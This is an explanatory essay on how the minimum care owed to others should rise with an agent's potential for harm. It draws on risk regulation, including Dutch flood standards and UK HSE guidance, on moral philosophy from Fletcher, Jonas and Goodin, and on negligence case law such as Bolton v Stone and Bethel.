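# How the minimum protection owed to others should scale with an agent's potential for harm

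## What is owed to others, and what can scale?

Anyone whose activities could injure other people owes those people some protection. A driver owes it to pedestrians, a chemical firm to its neighbours, a government to the towns behind its sea walls, and a developer of artificial intelligence to the people its systems affect. Few would deny that each owes at least some minimum, or that the minimum is higher for the operator of a nuclear reactor than for the owner of a garden shed. There is much less agreement on how the minimum should rise with the harm an agent could do. Moral philosophers, judges and safety regulators have all worked on this problem, but they often use different words for the same thing and sometimes the same word for different things, so this section defines its terms first.

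### Duties, standards and precautions

A duty of care is an obligation to take precautions against harming others. The standard of care is the test of whether someone's precautions were enough, and courts usually apply it by asking what a reasonable person would have done. The precautions themselves are concrete measures, such as a guard rail, a second valve or a warning.

These are easy to confuse, and the UK Supreme Court had to distinguish them in *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018). Michael Darnley, aged 26, went to a hospital emergency department in May 2010 after an assault and told the receptionist that he had taken a blow to the head and felt unwell. According to a note on the case by the barristers' chambers Parklane Plowden (2018), the receptionist told him to expect a wait of four to five hours but did not mention that a triage nurse, who sorts patients by urgency,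 would see him within about 30 minutes. Darnley left after 19 minutes, his condition worsened, and an ambulance brought him back.

The court held that a receptionist with no medical role did owe the patient a duty of care, as part of the established duty that hospitals owe to patients. The standard was that of "an averagely competent and well-informed person" doing that job, which, as clinicalnegligence.blog's *Caparo is no panacea* (2018) points out, allows for the pressures of a busy department. The receptionist could have met it with one accurate sentence about the nurse. In a commentary named after the case, the barrister Patricia Hitchcock concluded that judges must not confuse whether a duty exists with whether someone breached it.

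Of the three, the precautions can grow the most. A duty is close to a yes-or-no matter, and the wording of the standard barely changes from one activity to the next. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law reproduced in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, requires everyone to take "reasonable care under all the circumstances". The main circumstances it lists are how likely harm is, how severe it would be, and how burdensome the precautions are. The reactor operator and the shed owner therefore face the same test but must take very different precautions. Duties can also grow in number, because lawmakers can create extra ones for dangerous trades.

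### Potential for harm, probability and what remains

An agent's potential for harm is the worst harm it could plausibly cause, before precautions and whatever the likelihood. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), builds its whole method on a similar idea. In HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), a "hazard" is the potential for harm that lies in the nature of a thing, and a "risk" is the chance that the hazard will hurt someone in a particular way. A tank of flammable liquid is the same hazard in a desert and beside a school. The risk is not the same. (The document is old but current: in 2025 HSE was republishing its framework as web pages, with no intention of changing the principles.)

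The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common technical or everyday senses of the word, including an unwanted event, the cause of the event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its severity. Probability multiplied by severity is now the standard sense in many technical fields, though it entered risk analysis only with an American study of reactor safety in 1975. For comparing duties, it is better to keep the two quantities separate, so "risk" here means the probability of a harm together with its size, and "expected harm" means the two multiplied. A yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 of an accident that would kill 20 people is an expected harm of 0.02 deaths a year.

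Multiplying the probability of a harm by its size discards information, as two examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show. A 1-in-1,000 chance that one person dies amounts to 0.001 expected deaths, while a 1-in-100,000 chance that fifty people die amounts to 0.0005, so anyone who goes by expected deaths alone must prefer to risk the larger disaster. Exposing one identifiable person to a 90% chance of death amounts to 0.9 expected deaths, while exposing a hundred people to a 1% chance each amounts to 1, so the same rule favors the near-certain death of the one person. Those may be the right choices, but someone who thinks otherwise can't state the objection in terms of expected harm alone.

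Residual risk is the risk that remains after precautions. It has to be kept separate from potential for harm, or the reasoning becomes circular. If regulators measured a chemical plant's potential for harm with all its safeguards running, a well-guarded plant would seem to pose little danger, and its owner could cite the safeguards as grounds for removing them. Some measures do reduce the potential itself, such as replacing a flammable solvent with one that cannot burn. Installing sprinklers while keeping the solvent reduces only the residual risk.

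### One person's danger and the danger to many

Individual risk is the chance that one exposed person comes to harm, usually stated per year. The figure depends on what the definition assumes about that person. *The use of individual and societal risk criteria* explains that Dutch rules on hazardous industry assume an average, unprotected person who never leaves a given spot, so that the figure describes the place and planners can draw it on a map. For floods, where people may have days of warning, the paper suggests that it could make sense to account for evacuation too.

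Averages can also hide the people in most danger. HSE put the yearly risk of death from domestic gas in the late 1990s at about 1 in 1.5 million across the population of Great Britain, but the risk was higher for tenants whose landlords skipped the safety checks. For major industrial sites, HSE therefore instructs its staff in *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* to consider hypothetical people at the greatest risk, including people outside the site.

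Even an accurate estimate of the risk to each person doesn't account for how many people are at risk. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the example of a car with a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of killing someone through a technical fault. With 1,000 buyers, the expected toll is one death in a hundred years. With 10 million, it is 100 deaths a year, and there may well be a public outcry, although no individual owner is worse off.

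Those hundred deaths would occur one at a time. Regulators use "societal risk" in a stricter sense, to mean the chance that many people die in a single event. A limit on individual risk can miss this problem too. *The use of individual and societal risk criteria* explains that one explosion or toxic cloud may reach an area far larger than the zone in which anyone's individual risk is high. Thousands of people may each face a very small chance of death, but a single event could kill them all.

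### Two readings of "minimum protection"

"Minimum protection" can mean either the least care an agent must take or the most risk a person may be left with. People who argue about minimum standards often switch between the two meanings.

HSE uses both a minimum level of care and a maximum level of risk. It expects controls to meet the standards of relevant good practice "at a minimum", regardless of the risk estimates for a particular site. It also describes an "equity-based" way of setting rules, which starts from the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. In practice, this often becomes a limit on the risk to any individual.

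The minimum protection owed to people can rise with the potential for harm while the maximum risk anyone may face stays the same. Dutch flood policy is the clearest working example. According to the Delta Programme's *Delta Decision*, the government's goal is that by 2050 at the latest, nobody behind the main flood defences should face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood. ENW, the Dutch expert network on flood protection, derives the required strength of the defences from that limit. A resident's yearly risk is the probability of a flood, times the chance that a flood kills someone who is there, times the share of people who do not get out beforehand. Dividing the 1 in 100,000 limit by the last two numbers gives the highest permissible probability of flooding.

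Those numbers vary a great deal between polders, the low-lying tracts of land that dykes keep dry. A small, deep polder fills fast after a breach and leaves people little chance. If nobody evacuates, the arithmetic runs like this:

| Land behind the dyke | Chance that a flood kills a person there | Highest permissible chance of flooding, per year | Resident's risk of death, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
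| Shallow polder | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Large, deep polder | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Small, deep polder | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The ceiling in the last column is the same in every row, yet the dyke around the small, deep polder must be a hundred times as reliable as the one around the shallow polder. The ceiling also doesn't determine which precaution to take. Where nine in ten residents can leave in time, ENW's formula allows the dyke to be ten times less reliable.

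Suppose instead that the policy fixed the level of care, so that every dyke had to hold back all but a 1-in-1,000-year flood, and that nobody evacuated. A resident of the shallow polder would then face a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of drowning each year, while a resident of the small, deep one would face a 1-in-10,000 chance, which is a hundred times higher. Anyone who asks for "the same minimum for all" therefore has to say whether they mean the same care or the same risk.

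The protection required under the Dutch ceiling depends on how deadly a flood would be for each resident, but not on how many residents there are. The Delta Programme therefore requires more protection where a flood could kill large numbers of people or do great economic damage, and the common ceiling sets the standard for only about a third of the dyke segments. The ceiling was also not yet met everywhere in 2020, when about 80% of the roughly 9 million people behind the main defences had the base level of protection.

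### Three accounts of how duties rise

On the proportional account, the care required rises continuously with expected harm, which is weighed against the burden of precautions. A fence may be too expensive to require when one person is in danger but obligatory when ten are. The Restatement's three factors, the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of precautions, fit this account well.

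On the threshold account, duties change at a fixed line, such as a level of risk that nobody may impose. An agent may weigh the benefits and drawbacks of an activity that stays below the line, but no benefit is large enough to excuse one that crosses it.

On the graded account, duties rise in steps, and each tier of danger has its own set of required protections. Two agents in the same tier owe the same protections even if one is somewhat more dangerous. British workplace law works somewhat like this. Employers in general must assess their risks, operators with more severe hazards must also submit a written "safety case" to the Health and Safety Executive showing how they control those hazards, and a nuclear power station needs a licence.

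### The chemical store

An invented example lets us compare the accounts on the same facts. A firm stores chemicals near some houses. Without precautions, there is a 10% chance each year of an accident that would kill every neighbour within reach. The store could stand in any of three places, with 5, 50 or 500 neighbours within reach.

To keep the arithmetic simple, this example counts each death as a loss of £2 million, though the analysis behind the Dutch flood standards used €6.7 million. The worst accident then costs £10 million, £100 million or £1 billion, excluding property damage and the firm's own losses.

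The expected number of deaths is the number of people exposed times the risk to each, a quantity that Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, call the potential loss of life. For the store it works out as follows:

| Neighbours within reach | Loss in the worst accident | Each neighbour's risk of death, per year | Expected deaths, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | £10 million | 1 in 10 | 0.5 |
| 50 | £100 million | 1 in 10 | 5 |
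| 500 | £1 billion | 1 in 10 | 50 |

The three sites are equally dangerous to any one neighbour, but the third could do a hundred times as much harm in total as the first. The owner can buy better tanks, alarms, inspections or a wider strip of empty land, hold less of the chemical, or close the site. Which of these measures does the owner owe to 5 neighbours, to 50, and to 500?

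## Why should an agent who can do more harm owe more care?

If a 40-tonne lorry and a cyclist are heading towards a pedestrian at the same speed, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 100 kilograms, the lorry has 400 times as much kinetic energy. Most people would expect more care from the lorry driver. Under Rule H1 of *The Highway Code*, Britain's official guidance for road users, those in charge of the vehicles that can cause the greatest harm "bear the greatest responsibility to take care and reduce the danger they pose". The rule applies most strongly to drivers of lorries, buses, vans, cars and motorcycles. Cyclists also have a responsibility to reduce danger to pedestrians, and everyone, including pedestrians, must still look out for their own and other people's safety.

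Becky Spencer, in *Getting the message across about the changes to the Highway Code*, dates the rule to January 2022 and says many people do not know about it. The rule is advisory, so ignoring it does not by itself lead to prosecution, but lawyers can use it in court to help establish who was liable.

Rule H1 bases responsibility on how much harm a vehicle can do, not on how likely a collision is. The Code contains no argument for this. Philosophers and legal theorists have offered at least five, based on equal safety, reciprocity, consequences, power and vulnerability, and they justify different things.

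### The same safety for everyone

The simplest argument is that agents owe everyone the same level of safety. Without precautions, some activities would fall short of that level, and the most dangerous would fall furthest short, so the agents who run them must do the most to protect others. The Dutch flood ceiling follows this pattern, which is why the small, deep polder needs the most reliable dyke.

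To apply the argument to the road with invented figures, suppose a lorry whose driver took no special care would kill one pedestrian in every 100,000 encounters, and a bicycle one in every 10 million. If pedestrians are entitled to a risk no worse than 1 in 10 million from any passing vehicle, the cyclist already complies, but the lorry driver must become a hundred times safer. The driver owes this extra care only as a means of reaching the common level of risk, and would owe nothing further after reaching it, however heavy the lorry.

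It is hard to decide how much risk a common level should allow. Perhaps no lorry can ever be as safe as a bicycle. If so, a strict level would take lorries off the road and leave shops without food. A level loose enough for lorries would let cyclists ride a hundred times more dangerously than they do now. One solution is to let the useful activity exceed the common level, but make whoever runs it pay for the injuries.

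### Imposing more risk than one bears

George Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, defended roughly this view of American accident law. He started from the principle that each person is entitled to as much safety from risk as is compatible with the same safety for everyone else. People who drive, keep pets or play sport endanger one another to a roughly equal degree, so nobody is less secure than the rest. But someone who creates a risk "greater in degree and different in order" from the risks others impose in return leaves those others less secure. Fletcher argued that this person should pay for any injury that results, unless they have an excuse.

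Fletcher's clearest example is an aircraft. A pilot endangers the people in the houses below, who pose no danger to the pilot, so the pilot must pay for damage on the ground even after flying carefully. Two pilots in the same airspace endanger each other equally, so neither has a claim unless the other flew negligently. Liability also depends on the surroundings. In a nineteenth-century English case, water from a landowner's new reservoir burst into a neighbouring coal mine, and the landowner had to pay. Fletcher thought the result would have been different in textile country, where mills, dams and reservoirs were common and each owner could have flooded the others.

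This argument is about compensation, so it needs another step to justify requiring precautions. Fletcher held that people exposed to an unequal risk are not entitled to have the activity stopped, because society may need it. But he also described negligence as creating a risk well beyond what people in the same activity normally impose on each other. That implies a duty of care to keep the risk you impose on others down to the level they impose on you.

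Such a duty depends on the difference between the risks two parties impose on each other, not on the size of either risk. Fletcher treated motorists and ballplayers alike, although motorists impose grave risks on each other and ballplayers only slight ones. Two lorry drivers on an otherwise empty road would therefore owe each other no more than two cyclists would, although they could do each other far more damage. A lorry driver does owe more to a pedestrian, because motoring as a whole endangers pedestrians in a way that walking does not endanger motorists. Fletcher left open whether the risks from a car and a bicycle offset each other.

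Heidi Hurd (2003), in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, argued that George Fletcher's theory of nonreciprocal risk fails because nobody can sort risks into comparable kinds without being arbitrary. Suppose one neighbour keeps an ocelot, a wild cat that pounces from high places, and another hangs heavy safes over the pavement. Both impose "risks from above", but so do golfers and people who keep pigeons. Any two risks can be counted as the same kind if the description is broad enough, or as different kinds if it is narrow enough.

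A defender could stop sorting risks by kind and add up the chances of death and injury instead. The lorry and the bicycle then become easy to compare, because a cyclist can do very little to a driver in a steel cab. But the defender can then claim only that one risk is "greater in degree" than the other, not "different in order". The defender must also count many risks on both sides. As Hurd pointed out, a man with a pit bull may seem to endanger a neighbour who keeps only goldfish, until someone also counts the neighbour's tractor, pond and store of poison.

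Other writers have widened the exchange to include benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy outlines a view on which exposing a person to a risk can be acceptable if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, a pedestrian who never drives still benefits from food delivered by lorry. Gregory Keating (2000), in *Distributive and Corrective Justice*, urged accident lawyers to attend to the fair division of the burdens and benefits of risky activities. Adam Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, rejected reciprocity altogether, arguing that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who gained from the activity.

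Slavny's two considerations, profit and control, fit road cases better than comparing risks alone. If a haulier and a cyclist endangered each other equally, but only the haulier made money from the trip and only the haulier could see the collision coming, few people would excuse the haulier because the risks were equal. An imbalance of risk matters partly because it often accompanies an imbalance of profit and control.

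### Preventing more harm

Fletcher contrasted reciprocity with a rival approach that he thought had come to dominate the courts, in which judges weigh the social costs and benefits of a risk. In a short retrospective commentary in *This Week's Citation Classic*, Fletcher (1986) traced reciprocity to Kantian principles and the rival approach to utilitarian ones.

The utilitarian argument for rising care starts from the premise that harm is bad, whoever suffers it. A precaution that removes a given share of a danger prevents more harm when the danger is larger, so larger dangers justify more precautions, and more expensive ones. If a type of mirror prevented a tenth of fatal collisions, fitting it to lorries that killed 100 people a year would save 10 lives a year, while fitting it to bicycles that killed two people a year would save one life every five years.

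The argument works only if "harm" means expected harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bridge with a 50% chance of collapsing under one very heavy transport. If someone decides not to reinforce it and it holds, anyone judging by actual results would have to call that decision right. Judging by expected results avoids this, but it also means that potential harm must be weighted by its probability, so a lorry that leaves the depot once a year may deserve less attention than a fleet of delivery bicycles.

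Fletcher objected that the totals don't show who gains and who gets hurt. In his example, a tram company knows that its trams sometimes jump the tracks, but better rails would raise fares so much that a few accidents seem preferable on balance. He asked why passengers should prosper at the expense of innocent victims. The same problem arises in deciding who should take precautions. If a brighter jacket for a cyclist prevented as many deaths as a camera on a lorry, and cost less, a pure comparison of costs would put the burden on the cyclist.

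A utilitarian has a partial answer: a community can use totals of deaths and money to choose precautions and still make the tram company pay the people it injures. Fletcher also favoured taxing useful activities through damages over banning them. Damages settle who pays after a crash, but the cyclist would still have to wear the jacket. To shift that burden, a utilitarian has to count something besides deaths and money, such as the unfairness of having to protect oneself from other people's vehicles.

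### What power brings with it

The philosopher Hans Jonas derived responsibility directly from power, without comparing risks or adding up harms. Jonas (1972), in *Technology and Responsibility*, began with the fishermen in Sophocles' *Antigone*, who could cast their nets year after year without exhausting the sea. The Greeks therefore had no reason to think that people must look after the sea. Modern technology changed that by making people responsible for the whole biosphere "because of our power over it".

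In *The concept of responsibility*, Jonas (1981) argued that technological power has changed the nature and scope of human action. Because an ethics must suit the kinds of action and the powers it is meant to guide, he concluded that ethical theory needs review and perhaps revision. This argument shows only that the old rules may no longer fit. Jonas went further in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in English in 1984. As Daniel Chernilo (2017) explains in *Responsibility*, Jonas held there that the scope and kind of people's powers determine their responsibility, and that being able to take responsibility is enough to make someone responsible.

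His model was a newborn child. In his view, the child's need for care and the ability of the adults around it to provide that care create the duty, even though the child can offer nothing in return.

On this view, agents with more power are responsible for more and also have to find out more. A lorry driver, for example, has to know about blind spots that a cyclist can ignore. Jonas wrote that knowledge must be "commensurate with the causal scale of our action". He added that it never quite will be, because people's ability to act exceeds their ability to predict, so admitting ignorance becomes part of the duty.

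Critics can ask how the ability to do something could create an obligation. Jonas answered that living things value their own continued existence, and that this gives their existence a claim on those who can protect it. Chernilo, a generally sympathetic reader, finds this direct appeal to nature somewhat naive and even troubling. A more modest argument starts from the duty to avoid harming others. Anyone who already accepts that duty can agree that it extends as far as the effects of their actions. But this does not establish how fast the care owed should rise with potential harm. A driver with 400 times the kinetic energy does not necessarily owe 400 times the care, or even twice as much.

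### Those who depend on it

Susanne Moser (2016), in *Verantwortung im Spannungsfeld zwischen Machtentfaltung und Verletzlichkeit*, reads Jonas as reversing older theories of responsibility, in which subjects answered to a god, a sovereign or the law. On her reading, Jonas holds that the powerful must justify themselves to the vulnerable.

The political philosopher Robert Goodin based a general theory of responsibility on vulnerability in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985). According to Carl Stychin's *The vulnerable subject of negligence law* (2012), Goodin argued that you have responsibilities to others because they depend on you and are "particularly vulnerable to your actions and choices". He applied this even to many legal obligations that lawyers usually trace to a voluntary agreement. On this view, the more someone's safety depends on what you do, the more you owe that person. Dangerous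 equipment makes people's safety depend more heavily on whoever controls it, so the controller owes them more.

The Highway Code ranks road users by vulnerability as well as by their responsibility under Rule H1. Pedestrians, cyclists, horse riders and motorcyclists are most at risk in a collision, with children, older adults and disabled people at greater risk still. Motorcyclists are also among those with the greatest responsibility for others. Vulnerability and potential for harm are separate, and a duty based on vulnerability can rise even when the agent's potential for harm does not. A cyclist who passes a frail man of 85 on a shared path may owe him more care than a lorry driver owes to someone behind a steel barrier.

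Allan Beever, a legal theorist whom Stychin discusses, objected that if vulnerability created duties, the least foreseeable dangers would create the strongest ones. In a British case from the 1960s, a cement cover caused an explosion at a factory vat that injured a man nearby. Nobody could have foreseen that the cover would do this. That was why the man was so vulnerable, since he would hardly have stood there if anyone had known. Stychin replied that foreseeability remains a separate requirement, and that vulnerability explains what connects the two parties once the agent could have foreseen the harm. The reply succeeds, but it also concedes that nobody owes precautions merely because someone else is vulnerable.

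### A strong person in a crowd

All five arguments support requiring extra care from the lorry driver, at least towards pedestrians. But consider someone walking through a packed railway station who is twice as strong as anybody nearby and could injure several people before anyone intervened. The arguments lead to different conclusions about whether this person owes the crowd more care than the other passengers do.

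Under the reciprocity argument, a strong person walking through a crowd does not owe others more care, as long as they walk like everyone else. People in a crowd jostle one another roughly equally, and this person adds nothing to the shared risk. The arguments from equal safety and consequences lead to nearly the same answer, except that the person should leave more room if an accidental bump from them knocks people over. They don't need a special duty not to punch, because everyone already has that duty, although a strong person who broke it would do more damage.

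Greater strength therefore calls for extra precautions only where it changes how ordinary behaviour affects others. A lorry's weight makes any collision more dangerous to others, whatever the driver intends, while a person's strength mostly has no effect on others until the person decides to use it. This makes Rule H1's ranking of vehicles more convincing than a similar ranking of pedestrians by strength would be.

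The case is awkward for the view that responsibility simply follows power, since that view implies that the strong walker owes more at every step. But if the crowd surges and a child falls, the strong walker may be the only one who can hold people back, and then their strength plainly affects what they ought to do.

### A dangerous thing that nobody uses

A man who inherits a drum of poison and locks it in his cellar still imposes a risk, even if he never opens it. The drum may rust, a burglar may take it, or the house may catch fire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, engineers prefer removing a hazard to guarding it because an unforeseen event can set it off as long as it exists. The judges in the reservoir case reasoned similarly about a thing that is "harmless whilst it remain there" but will do damage if it escapes.

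Hurd concluded that a risk wrongs nobody if nobody knew about it and it came to nothing. If a safe hangs over the pavement but does not fall, and a passer-by never learns of it, Hurd thought the passer-by's life has gone no worse. She accepted that the person who hung the safe may still be culpable, and that the criminal law may have good reason to punish reckless driving, for example, even when nobody is hurt.

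Her argument is an objection to compensating the passer-by. It is a much weaker objection to a duty to take precautions, because the owner must decide whether to buy a better lock before he knows whether anything will happen.

Potential for harm also affects how sure he needs to be that the drum won't leak. Suppose he wants to limit the expected harm to at most one death per thousand years. If a leak could kill one person, a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 is low enough. If it could kill a thousand, the chance can be no higher than 1 in a million. He can't tell from ten years without a leak whether the risk is that low, because even at 1 in 1,000 he would have a 99% chance of seeing no leak in that time. The more harm a leak could do, the less he can rely on there having been none so far, and the more he needs other evidence, such as an inspection of the drum.

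So unused potential for harm creates a limited duty to find out what the thing could do and to keep it contained. How much more the owner must do depends on the remaining risk. If he has the poison chemically destroyed, both the potential and the duty are gone.

### Power to harm and power to prevent

The drum's owner can both harm his neighbours and prevent that harm. These are separate powers, though they are easy to treat as one because the same person usually has both. A list of factors from an Australian appeal court, which Stychin reproduces, includes the defendant's control over avoiding the harm and, as a separate entry, the degree of danger in the activity or substance.

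Responsibility for driving can change with control even when the potential for harm stays the same. A self-driving car is as heavy and as fast as any other car, but under The Highway Code, the person in the driving seat is not responsible for how it drives while it is properly driving itself. They must stay awake and be ready to take over when the car prompts them, and they become responsible for the driving again when they take back control.

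Fletcher's excuses have a similar basis. He discussed a cab driver who jumped from his moving cab near a crowd of pedestrians to escape a gunman, and dog owners who had no reason to know that their dogs were vicious. Both the driver and the owners created an unequal risk, but nobody could fairly have expected them to avoid it. On Fletcher's account, the victim keeps a right to compensation in principle but cannot collect from someone who has an excuse.

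Often, though, a person who could not prevent the harm when it happened could have prevented it earlier. The reservoir owner was not legally liable for the negligence of the independent engineers and contractors he relied on, but he could have decided not to put a reservoir there. Similarly, if a firm says it can't control its product, that may be a reason it should not have released it.

The fallen child in the station is the reverse case, because the strong passenger can prevent the injury but did nothing to create the danger. That passenger owes help, which goes beyond a duty of care. Jonas's favourite example, the newborn, also concerns adults who can save a child, so it is weaker support for the idea that people who can do more damage owe more care.

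When the power to harm and the power to prevent harm belong to different agents, the duty depends on the power to prevent, because nobody can owe a precaution they have no means of taking. The power to harm helps to decide who should act first and who should pay. Suppose a valve is leaking at the chemical store, and both the owner and a passer-by could close it. The owner should do it. If only the passer-by can reach the valve, she should close it, and if doing so ruins her coat, the owner should pay for it.

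### Five neighbours or five hundred

The chemical store shows which of the arguments support a duty that keeps rising as more people are put at risk. Without precautions, every neighbour faces a 1-in-10 chance of death each year, whether there are 5, 50 or 500 of them. If each may face no more than 1 in 100,000, the owner must cut the risk by a factor of 10,000 at all three sites. For a utilitarian, however, the number of neighbours matters, because an alarm that halves the chance of an accident saves an average of 0.25 lives a year among 5 neighbours and 25 among 500, so it is worth a hundred times as much at the larger site.

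| Argument | Does care rise as the danger to each neighbour rises? | Does it rise because there are more neighbours? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal safety | Yes, until each neighbour has the common level of safety | No |
| Reciprocity | Yes, unless the neighbours endanger the owner just as much | No, though more people could claim compensation |
| Consequences | Yes | Yes |
| Power | Yes, at no stated rate | Yes, at no stated rate |
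| Vulnerability | Yes, especially if the neighbours cannot protect themselves | Not for any one neighbour, though more people have a claim |

The arguments from equal safety and reciprocity support more precautions from more dangerous agents, but only to keep each person's safety constant. Once an agent has reduced everyone's risk to the proper level, neither argument supports doing more. The argument from vulnerability supports a stronger duty to each person as that person depends more on the agent, but it provides no way to add up many people's claims. Only the arguments from consequences and from power make the size of the possible disaster matter in its own right, and only the argument from consequences provides a way to calculate how much it matters.

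## How does the law raise the care it requires as danger rises?

After an accident, courts usually decide case by case how much care was enough. In common-law countries such as Britain, the United States and Australia, judges develop much of the law through these decisions. They generally apply the same test, reasonable care, to a nuclear reactor as to a garden shed. But they have disagreed about whether the most dangerous activities need a stricter standard, and about who should bear the loss when such an activity injures someone despite every reasonable precaution.

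### One standard, more precautions

An American grocery store kept baskets of vegetables by its entrance, and leaves fell as customers carried what they had picked inside for weighing. A customer, Mrs Foy, slipped on a collard leaf and sued. Her lawyers asked the judge to tell the jury that the owner had to take "more than the usual precautions" and might owe a "higher degree" of care. The judge instructed the jurors only on reasonable care, and they found for the store.

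In *Foy v. Friedman* (1960), the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia upheld the verdict, quoting the first Restatement of Torts (1934): "The greater the danger, the greater the care which must be exercised." On this view, the standard stays constant, but what a person must do to meet it depends on the facts. According to the same passage, the care required depends on how much harm carelessness would probably cause and how useful the act is, so an ambulance driver may take a corner faster than someone out for a drive.

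Mrs Foy's lawyers had also asked for an instruction that the owner must keep the entrance free of debris "at all times". The D.C. Circuit rejected it because it would have made the owner an insurer of his customers' safety. Reasonable care might require him to sweep more often beside a busy vegetable counter, but it did not require him to prevent every slip.

Washington's Supreme Court drew a finer distinction in *Ulve v. City of Raymond* (1957), holding that greater danger changes the *amount* of care a person must take but not the *degree*. On a foggy night in 1952, a motorist named Ulve drove off a dock in Raymond and died in the river. The city had put no signs at the last turning before the dock, and his widow sued. The trial judge told the jurors that anyone driving in fog must use "a very high degree of care" for his own safety, and they found for the city. The Supreme Court agreed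 that she should have a new trial. It borrowed an example from William Prosser, who wrote a leading American textbook on injury law. A blind man does not owe a higher degree of care than a sighted one, but he must take the precautions that an ordinary reasonable man would take if he were blind.

The same reasoning made the city's position harder to defend. Because other people had already driven off the dock or nearly done so, a jury could find the place inherently dangerous and expect signs to match that danger.

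Justice Finley of the Washington Supreme Court agreed with the result but doubted that jurors could see any difference between an amount of care and a degree of it. Jurors in New Jersey had this trouble in the case of a driver named Cyphers, who had pulled out from the kerb to make a U-turn and collided with another car. The judge had defined negligence as a failure to take reasonable care, but had added that a driver making a U-turn must use "great care". The jurors sent a note asking which of the two they should consider. In *Ambrose v. Cyphers* (1959), the New Jersey Supreme Court explained that the phrases need not conflict, because in some circumstances reasonable care means great care.

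Finley was probably right about jurors, but the distinction also affects who decides. If danger changes only the amount of care required, jurors decide how much was enough once they know the facts, whereas if certain activities carry a higher standard, judges have partly decided in advance. The New Jersey Supreme Court allowed some of this when it held that judges may fix the amount of care themselves where experience uniformly shows what a reasonable person would do, as the state's courts had done for firearms and other dangerous things. A fixed requirement for a particular danger fits the graded account, although the general standard around it is proportional.

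### The highest degree of care

American courts once held common carriers (businesses that transport the public, such as railways and bus companies) to a separate standard of care. In the nineteenth century, New York's highest court required carriers to use "the utmost care, so far as human skill and foresight can go". Early steam trains had few safety features and injured huge numbers of people, and passengers depended entirely on the company to protect them.

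The court abandoned the rule in *Bethel v. New York City Transit Authority* (1998). In June 1989, a folding seat on a Manhattan bus collapsed under a passenger and hurt his back. He could not prove that the Transit Authority knew about the defect. But repair records showed work on a "Lift Wheelchair" 11 days earlier, and he argued that a proper inspection would have revealed the problem. The trial judge told the jurors that the authority owed "the highest degree of care that human prudence and foresight can suggest", and they found for the passenger.

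The New York Court of Appeals ordered a new trial under the ordinary standard of reasonable care. Public transport had become at least as safe as private travel, and the court doubted that anyone could use more care than is reasonable. It also thought the old instruction encouraged jurors to look for faults in the carrier's conduct. The ordinary standard could still require more precautions where the danger was extreme. In an earlier New York case, it had required extra precautions from a company that ran high-voltage lines through a residential area.

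The old rule had also produced odd results. It applied to track, machinery and equipment whose failure could kill, but not to careless driving or broken station platforms. A passenger could therefore demand more care over a defective part than over a careless driver. Judges also had to decide whether something like a folding seat was dangerous enough for the rule to apply.

In 2007 the New York Court of Appeals applied the new rule to a bus company. The jury had heard about the care that a "reasonably prudent bus company" would take, knowing the risks of its trade. Such a company has to do far more than someone giving a friend a lift, although both owe reasonable care. Not every state has made the change. According to an undated Illinois Courts document, carriers owe passengers the highest degree of care, even in protecting them from assault by other passengers.

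Colorado combines the two approaches. Its judges treat reasonable care as the only standard, but for a few businesses they tell jurors that reasonable care means the highest degree of care. They may do this only where "all minds concur" that a business is highly dangerous to the public. Electricity and propane suppliers qualify, but ski areas do not. For electricity suppliers, the state's Supreme Court gave three reasons: electricity is inherently dangerous, the companies have expertise, and ordinary people cannot recognise or guard against some of the dangers. These reasons resemble the philosophers' arguments from power and vulnerability.

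*Imperial Dist. Services v. Forrest* (1987) showed the limits of this short list. A distribution firm took unwanted goods, including a barrel of corrosive cleaning fluid, to a waste dump. A compactor crushed the barrel, and about a cup of the fluid hit a worker standing 15 to 25 feet away. He lost the sight in his left eye and part of the sight in his right. The trial judge instructed the jurors only on reasonable care, and they found for the firm. The Colorado Supreme Court let the verdict stand because reasonable people could disagree about how dangerous the delivery was, but it suggested that judges should also tell jurors that the care required increases in proportion to the risk.

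These cases show that a fixed tier can cover too much or too little. New York's tier covered a whole trade, so a rule made for exploding boilers was applied to a bus seat. Colorado's covers only undisputed dangers, so it left out a chemical that blinded a man in one eye. The single standard avoids both problems, but under it people who run dangerous businesses get less warning of what a jury will expect.

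### Very small risks

Greater danger calls for more care, but some risks are so small that a reasonable person may ignore them. In the English case *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a batsman hit a cricket ball out of a ground near Manchester, and it struck Miss Stone in the road about 100 yards away. Players had hit balls out of the ground only about six times in thirty years, and the road was quiet. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided that the club was not negligent. The club could foresee that a ball might hit someone, but the chance was too small to require the club to raise its fence or stop playing.

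Lord Reid held that a court should consider both how likely an injury is and how serious it would probably be. So the more serious the possible injury, the less likely it must be before people may ignore the risk. If something that could destroy the street left the ground once in five years, nobody would call the risk negligible.

Lord Reid did not think the difficulty of precautions should count. He thought that if cricket created a substantial risk at that ground, nobody should play it there. That sounds more like a threshold than a balance. By contrast, the American judge Learned Hand's formula of 1947 and the English mining case *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) both count the burden of precautions.

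Lord Reid moved closer to weighing risk against the cost of precautions in a 1966 case about a ship that leaked furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil caught fire and damaged other ships. The Privy Council, a London court that then heard appeals from Australia, held the ship's operators liable even though the risk of fire was small. Lord Reid explained that a reasonable person would ignore a small risk only for a good reason, such as the cost of removing it. The operators had no such reason, since stopping the leak would have cost them nothing and letting it continue wasted their oil.

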